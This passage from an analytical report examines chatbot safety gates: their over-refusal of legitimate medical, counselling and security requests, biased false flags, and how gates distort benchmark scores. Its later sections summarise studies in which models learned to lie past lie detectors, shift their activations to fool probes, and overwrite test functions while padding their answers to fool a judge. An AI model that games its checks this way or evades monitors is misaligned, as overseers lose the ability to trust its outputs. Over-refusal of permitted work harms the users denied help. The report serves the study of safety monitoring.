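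A value of 1 means equal treatment. If a system wrongly flags 3% of all acceptable texts and 15% of those about men, the value for men is 5. OpenAI's service came close to this on the part of the collection that includes film and television summaries. On the same part, Claude with Anthropic's moderation prompt wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men.

The worst-affected group varied with the system and the kind of text. On social media posts and similar writing, OpenAI's service flagged acceptable texts about non-Christian religions at 2.19 times the overall rate. A statistical analysis that controlled for text length and type found that all the systems treated this group worse. Google's Perspective came closest to equal treatment, and its worst ratio was 1.58, for LGBT people. Its developers had worked on unequal treatment for years, which suggests that other companies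 could reduce it too.

The reasons for wrongful flags often followed stereotypes. Systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about gay or straight people as sexual. Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 of the film, television and AI-related texts that the OpenAI service had wrongly flagged, and 25 of these texts had sexual content that the labels treated as acceptable. The study sorted texts by subject, not author, so it measures how systems treat writing about a group and doesn't directly show how often members of that group have their own messages blocked.

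*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services wrongly flagged speech about Black, LGBTQIA+, Muslim and Jewish people, including replies to hate speech and slurs that a group had reclaimed. The same services missed much of the hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latino people. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce wrongful flags for the first groups but miss more hate against the second. Retraining the classifiers would be a better remedy because they relied too much on words that name a group.

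A user's chance of a wrongful block also depends on which company's moderation system the chatbot uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences, especially those about some groups.

### Questions about health and suicide

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged several questions in the medical test, including one a palliative care nurse might ask, about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients. The 7.4% false-positive rate, however, comes from exam questions, which are longer and more formal than most of what patients type.

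In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, OpenAI's service 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Llama Guard was applying its own policy, but that policy makes little sense for a counselling service, whose purpose is to give advice.

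The systems also missed most of the harmful therapist replies. Llama Guard caught 34% of them, OpenAI's service 9% and ShieldGemma 3%. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing, because it flagged harmless replies almost as often as harmful ones. A version of Mistral that the team trained on counselling answers caught 51%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.58, which is still too low for a reliable gate.

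A block can be harmful even when a chatbot shouldn't answer the request in full. One of Li and colleagues' ten categories covers drugs for suicide, and they scored responses separately for withholding the dangerous details and offering useful, safe guidance. A Llama model with no gate averaged 96.2 out of 100 on this score across all ten categories. Putting Llama Guard 3 in front of it reduced unsafe responses from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the safe-guidance score fell to 1.3. Counting only unsafe responses would have made this look like an improvement.

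### Security professionals

People who defend computer systems use the same vocabulary as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 together refused 291 of them (12.2%).

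The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing a system's configuration and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

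These are old models, and the refusals came from the models themselves. The results are still relevant to gates because refusals could be predicted fairly well from an embedding of the request alone (AUROC 0.827), so a gate that scores embeddings could easily make the same mistakes.

### Detectors that mistake answers for refusals

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, then checked the method on 200 responses that three of them had labelled by hand. The search flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, the labellers marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses the search flagged were not refusals, and that it missed five real ones.

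The phrases included "could be used for", so a full explanation of a piece of malware that ended with a warning about misuse would count as a refusal. Answers about exploits probably contain more of these warnings than other answers, which may exaggerate the gap between 30.5% and 11.2%. The overall figure of 12.2% is hard to correct because the hand-checked sample evidently contained a much larger share of refusals than the full data.

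A newer detector can have the same weakness. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusals, using embeddings and a similarity threshold of 0.6. If the opening matches, the response counts as a refusal whatever follows. The detector could therefore record a refusal when a chatbot begins with "I'm afraid I can't diagnose you" and then gives three paragraphs of useful advice.

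Language models are better at detecting refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven methods on 2,250 XSTest responses that people had labelled. The best method, the guard model GuardReasoner-8B, matched the human label on 95.1% of them, close to the 97.9% agreement between two people. But it counted 5.8% of the non-refusals as refusals. If a chatbot refused 2% of harmless questions, a detector with these error rates would report about 7.6%. Teams should therefore have someone read the flagged responses before they report a low over-refusal rate.

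### Labels on the prompt instead of the answer

Some test sets label only the prompt, so testers treat every answer to a harmful prompt as harmful. If a gate correctly releases a safe answer to such a prompt, testers count it as a false negative. In the 6,000 prompts that Mishra and colleagues tested, the prompt and response labels matched only about half the time.

Zhao and colleagues label queries and responses separately. Their test set has safe and unsafe responses to the same harmful query, so a gate can't score well by judging the query alone. For 1,000 of the unsafe responses, they also had a model write a safe version with the same length, tone and level of detail, so a gate can't score well by, for example, treating shorter responses as safe.

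The same project shows another way a test can become too easy. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes the cases that are hardest to judge, so a gate's score on the remaining items may overstate how well it handles borderline requests.

### Settings chosen on the test data

Developers who choose a threshold or other setting because it gives the best result on the test set will usually overestimate how well the system performs on new data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Anthropic combined classifiers in pairs and chose the weight for each pair that let through the fewest attacks in the test set. This probably inflated the result only slightly for the best pair, a probe and a small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

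The standard precaution is to keep three separate datasets, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Kramár and colleagues do this for their Gemini probes. They measure false positives separately on short prompts that tend to trigger the probes and on long samples of random traffic. The long samples appear only in the final test, so the probes can't have been adjusted to fit them.

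### Test prompts unlike real traffic

Every XSTest prompt is a one-sentence question in English, but real users paste in documents, make typing errors and refer to things they mentioned ten messages earlier. *Beyond the Single Turn* points out that most tests of refusal use single messages, although people often discuss their mental health with chatbots over long conversations. A gate could therefore allow every message in a test and still interrupt most long conversations about depression.

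Prompts written by a language model are also a poor substitute for real users' messages. HaloGuard's developers warn that such prompts tend to be tidy and uniform, which makes a guard look more accurate than it would be with real users. To reduce the problem, the developers imitated the style of real messages.

Testing a gate on deliberately borderline prompts can make it look worse than it is. When Anthropic set the thresholds for its 2025 classifiers, it allowed refusals to rise by up to five percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of such prompts. On Claude.ai traffic, the increase was less than half a percentage point. Anthropic needed the OR-Bench figure to judge how the gate affects people with unusual questions, and the traffic figure to estimate how often it will block an average user.

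### Refusals that drop out of the count

When the guard is itself a chatbot, it may refuse to judge the text. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which language models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless items. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless items.

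The published error rates leave out items the guard declined to answer, so Opus 4.8's detection rate is based on 29 of the 100 toxin items. The real rates depend on what the surrounding software does with the omitted items. If it blocks them, Sonnet 5's false-positive rate is at least 37%. If it lets them through, Opus 4.8 misses at least 71% of the toxin items.

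## Whether gates improve behaviour or hide it

A company that adds a gate to its chatbot may report that the chatbot now behaves better. This could mean that users receive fewer harmful answers or that the model writes fewer harmful drafts, and a gate can achieve the first without the second. Most outsiders see only what the gate releases, which limits what they can find out about the model.

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A gate catches 90% of the harmful drafts and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it releases 100 harmful drafts and 989,010 acceptable ones. The gate reduces the harmful share of answers delivered to users to 100/989,110, or about 0.01%, but the harmful share of drafts the model produces stays at 0.1%.

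Now suppose the next version of the model writes ten times as many harmful drafts, 10,000 per million, but the company has improved the gate so that it catches 99% of them. Users still receive 100 harmful answers, about 0.01% of those delivered. A researcher who could read only the released answers would see no difference between the two versions.

In a milder case, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several settings where the model works as an agent, including when facing prompt injection. Anthropic's safeguards compensated for this in practice, so people using the full system were about as well protected as before.

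### The case for judging by delivery

A harmful draft can't hurt anyone until someone reads it. If an editor cuts a libel before the newspaper goes to print, its target has nothing to sue over, even if the reporter would write it again. Chatbot users likewise have little reason to care about drafts they never see. The argument is weaker for AI agents, whose output includes actions such as sending an email, unless the gate checks each action before the agent takes it.

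Gates are also easier to change than models. Anthropic retrained classifiers twice in the summer of 2026 to change which requests Fable 5 would answer. Retraining the model itself can have side effects. When the Qwen team trained a small model to give safer answers, its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2% in reasoning mode, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. An operator can move a gate's threshold in minutes and log every score. The operator can also show an auditor which drafts the gate blocked, whereas a model that has learned to refuse leaves no record of what it would otherwise have written.

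### Where the behaviour comes back

All of these advantages disappear when someone runs the model without the gate. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested each of their gates on the same stored set of drafts, so the fall in the share of harmful prompts answered, from 73.2% to 2.4%, came entirely from the gating. Without a gate, the same model would still answer 73.2% of them.

This matters most for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The developer can publish a guard model alongside the chatbot, as the Qwen team does, but can't make anyone use it.

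Closed models come in several configurations too. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi lists a score of 84% to 93% for Mythos on a test called ProgramBench, but Fable's classifiers block the test's tasks. The ability is therefore present in both products, and it can be used by a vetted partner with access to Mythos or by someone who stole the weights.

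A gate's effect can depend on the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code on every test that was not about biosecurity. A refusal rate measured in one harness may therefore not predict the rate in another.

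Critics of gates also worry that if a gate removes nearly all the bad answers before users see them, users will stop complaining and the team will have less reason to fix the model. But the gate's log also gives the team a list of the model's failures that it would not otherwise have. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone at the company is assigned to read that log, though there is little direct evidence either way.

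### What testers could learn about Fable 5

Independent testers of Fable 5 found that they could not measure the model without also measuring its gate. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the testing company Vals AI recorded accuracies of both 93.18%, which put Fable second, and 55.56%, which put it 94th.

Both scores come from the same test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model refused many biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company sent refused tasks to Opus 4.8. The higher score includes Opus's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the lower score counts every refusal as a failure.

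The two scores also give a range for how often Fable refused. Opus must have supplied the difference of 37.62 percentage points, so Fable refused at least 37.62% of the questions. It refused at most 44.44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%.

The same calculation works for other tests:

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures | Only tasks Fable did alone |
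|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Fable 5) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89% to 100% |
| MedQA, medical exam questions (Fable 5) | No fallback used | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | 85.02% | 79.03% | About 86% |
| SRE Bench (Fable 5.1) | 22.90% | 10.69% | About 42% |

The figures for Fable 5.1 come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which gives both scores and the number of tasks in which a fallback model took part. On SRE Bench, a fallback took part in 195 of 262 tasks. The scores imply that the system solved 60 tasks, 32 of them with a fallback's help, so Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone.

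Customers will get results like those in the first column if they have set up a fallback, and like those in the second if they haven't. The third column is the best guide to the model's own ability, but the gate doesn't choose tasks at random. The 67 tasks that Fable did alone on SRE Bench may have been easier than the rest, in which case 42% overstates its ability.

An overall average can hide all of this. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a single blended score of 64.9 for its own index and disclosed that Opus was substituted on about 8% of tasks. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

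Agents' Last Exam is a test of long tasks that Snorkel AI describes as co-led by a group at UC Berkeley. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone on this test, and that the pass rate was 17.6% when its safeguards switched the work to Opus. The combined rate was 22.0%, below GPT-5.5's 24.0%.

These figures appear inconsistent, because the combined rate implies that Opus took part in about 15% of tasks, while the same article reports that Fable refused about 35%. The evaluators may have calculated the rates on different sets of tasks. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search for the switches, and a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

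*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately on eight tests. Fable refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the test. On MedQA, it came last of four models when refusals counted as errors and first when they were excluded. It missed 258 questions, 215 of which all three other models had answered correctly.

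Leaving out refusals is not entirely fair either, because it compares Fable on the questions it answered with the other models on the whole exam. The refused questions also differed in subject, with preclinical science making up 92.3% of them, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable answered.

The most extreme result came from RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, where Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Fable's published score for naming the right disease first is 0.36%. That is four out of 1,122, so the score must count refusals as failures, although Okonkwo and colleagues describe it as a score on the six usable answers. When they retried the refused cases with a reworded prompt, Fable answered 104 and got 39.4% of those right. Opus 4.8 had scored 27.4%, though on the full set.

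Okonkwo and colleagues also found that Opus never answered when Fable refused, and thought this contradicted Anthropic's description of the fallback. The likelier explanation is that developers have to enable the fallback themselves.

A change to the gate can look like a change in the model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the June version of the model with the one Anthropic released with extra safeguards after the suspension. The score for debugging software from monitoring data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting systems together fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Mercor writes that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". But Anthropic had warned that its new classifier would flag more harmless debugging work, so the model may have been as good at diagnosis as before.

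How much a block hurts performance also depends on the surrounding software. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* covers cases where a second model takes over, but an agent may also carry on after a blocked reply. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks such as moving objects, attempts with a blocked reply succeeded only 5% of the time in one client program, but about as often as attempts with no block in another.

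Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to share its private questions on those terms and chose not to run its full tests, so the safeguards around Fable left outsiders without those results.

### When flagged drafts become training data

A gate does change the model if the developer uses the gate's decisions for training. The developer can pair a flagged draft with a released one and train the model to prefer the second. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new drafts and loses points whenever a detector flags one. Either method could teach the model to stop producing harmful text, or merely to produce harmful text that the detector misses.

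Here are two ways that training could turn out for the model in the earlier example. The figures are harmful drafts per million:

| | Before training | Behaviour removed | Detector partly evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000 | 100 | 550 |
| Caught by the gate | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered to users | 100 | 100 | 550 |

In the middle column, the model has replaced all 900 drafts that the gate used to catch with harmless ones. In the last column, it has replaced half of them and learned to write the other half to get past the gate. That model writes 45% fewer harmful drafts than before, but 5.5 times as many reach users. The gate catches nothing harmful in either case, so nobody can tell from its log which has happened.

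A model can also pass a detector by refusing. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train a 4-billion-parameter chatbot. In the simplest version, the chatbot earned one point if Qwen3Guard rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, and zero otherwise. All the training prompts came from harmful categories, so the chatbot could earn the maximum score by refusing every time.

The team then tried a reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, though less heavily than unsafe answers. Like OpenAI's safe-completions reward, it made a bare refusal a poor choice. To avoid grading the chatbot with the detector that had trained it, the team used two other models as judges. These are the results without reasoning mode:

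| | Before training | Guard's verdict only | Verdict and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Requests refused | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |

The second reward produced a real improvement, since both outside judges rated far more answers safe and refusals fell. The size of the improvement is less certain because the judges' ratings of the final model differ by nearly 12 points. The 96.6% figure for the first reward also needs careful interpretation because about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. The same model scored 19.5% on a mathematics test, slightly above its original 19.1%, which it could not have done if it had refused nearly everything. It had probably learned to refuse prompts like those in its training.

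### Experiments on evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where training rewards lies that escape detection. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer truthfully or lie about information it had been given. A detector used the activations of a Llama model to flag suspected lies. In the labels used for training, a truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Undetected lies scored highest to reflect the preferences of hurried human raters who favour a pleasing falsehood.

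If the detector catches a share q of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns, on average,

$$2(1-q)-q=2-3q$$

This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if q is below one third. But after reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the model lied in 93% of its answers. It had evidently learned which lies the detector would miss. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.

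Training on fixed pairs of answers was much safer than reinforcement learning. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the resulting model lied 15% of the time, and the rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Fixed pairs give the model far less information about what the detector misses than reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and learns which ones score well. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also kept the reinforcement-learning version honest, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies.

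Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also trained on pairs of replies. They had a small Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and trained it to prefer the reply that a detector rated least toxic over the one rated most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% when the detector was a single probe on the model's activations, and to 11% when it was a classifier run on the text.

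They then checked whether new probes could still recognise toxic replies from the model's activations. After training with one probe, a new probe had an AUROC of 0.926, so toxicity was still easy to detect. After training with the text classifier, the AUROC was only 0.770. This is surprising, because one might expect training against probes to make toxicity harder for probes to detect.

The result is encouraging but weak. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. They used the same text classifier to measure toxicity and to train one of the models, so the 11% may partly reflect replies that suited that classifier.

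In the most detailed study of evasion, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole. The model could get full marks by overwriting the function that tested its code. The researchers deducted points whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged this cheating, and repeated each experiment ten times with the data in a different order each time.

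Most of the runs still ended in cheating. Under the judge, the model's cheating answers increasingly included reassuring extras. An explanation followed the code in 29% of them, compared with 5% without the judge, and labelled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features was very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains how the answers evaded it.

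The model first exploited cases that the probe had always misjudged. Later the model's internal representations shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have from the original model's activations. The model had no direct access to the probe and learned this only from the points it lost.

High accuracy before training did not keep a detector effective during training. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time but made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as the real detectors, even where the real ones had been more accurate at the start, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Real detectors make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, as earlier sections showed for unusual languages and fictional framing, and training rewards the model for exploiting them.

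One improved probe came close to solving the problem. The team trained it on examples of cheating from three earlier runs, and it suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the model's representations still shifted enough to lower the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the probe a less reliable check on the model's behaviour.

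The results of the four experiments are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. Models evaded detection most when they could experiment freely against a detector with consistent blind spots, and much less in the two studies that used fixed pairs. All four experiments used small models, and only the Qwen team trained on the verdicts of a general safety guard. Cundy and Gleave point out that larger models may be easier to monitor but also quicker to discover what a detector misses.

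### Telling improvement from concealment

Running the model with the gate off is the most direct way to find out whether the model itself has improved. The tester gives the old and new versions the same prompts and compares the drafts. OpenAI switches its safeguards off for some tests, but outsiders usually can't, so they depend on the company to publish the results or give them special access.

An operator can do part of this without exposing users, by storing blocked drafts and having people review a sample. But a gate that stops the request leaves no draft to review. In one of Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, 266 of Fable's 305 refusals contained no text, which suggests that the gate usually fired before the model wrote anything. The operator would have to generate drafts for such requests separately in a closed test.

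The rate of flagged drafts over time takes less work to collect but is easy to misread. It can show whether the model has changed only if the gate, the threshold and the kind of traffic stay the same. Anthropic's biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in August 2026 because the company had narrowed the classifier, so the drop doesn't show whether Fable had changed.

The total number of flags is also a poor measure of the model's behaviour when harm is rare. In the example at the start of this section, the gate flags 10,890 drafts, of which 9,990 are false positives. If the model stopped writing the 900 harmful drafts that the gate catches, the total would fall by only about 8%. To track the model's behaviour, a team has to read a sample of the flagged drafts and count the harmful ones.

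Even that count would be zero in both training outcomes in the earlier table. A second detector that the developer has kept out of training can distinguish the two. If it catches 80% of harmful drafts of every kind, it will find 80 per million where training has removed the behaviour and 440 where the model has learned to evade the gate. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping such a detector in reserve.

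The second detector needs to make different mistakes from the first. Wehner and Fritz kept their reserve probes out of the model's training, but those probes had learned from labels supplied by the same text classifier, so they could share its blind spots. The developer also has to recheck the second detector's accuracy after training, ideally against people's judgements of released answers, because Wong and colleagues found that accuracy measured beforehand was a poor guide. If the developer uses the second detector's scores to choose between models, that detector is no longer fully independent.

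Testers can interpret these checks properly only if the company discloses each intervention. They can recognise a refusal, but when Fable's original safeguard on advanced AI work weakened an answer, they would have blamed the model.

Some evaluators now disclose how much of a result came from a fallback model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had written about 4% of the output in its test of Fable 5.1, and Vals AI published the counts needed to calculate Fable's results alone. Evaluators should also report the gate's date and version. Without them, a reader of Mercor's two debugging scores could easily conclude that Fable had become worse at programming over the summer.
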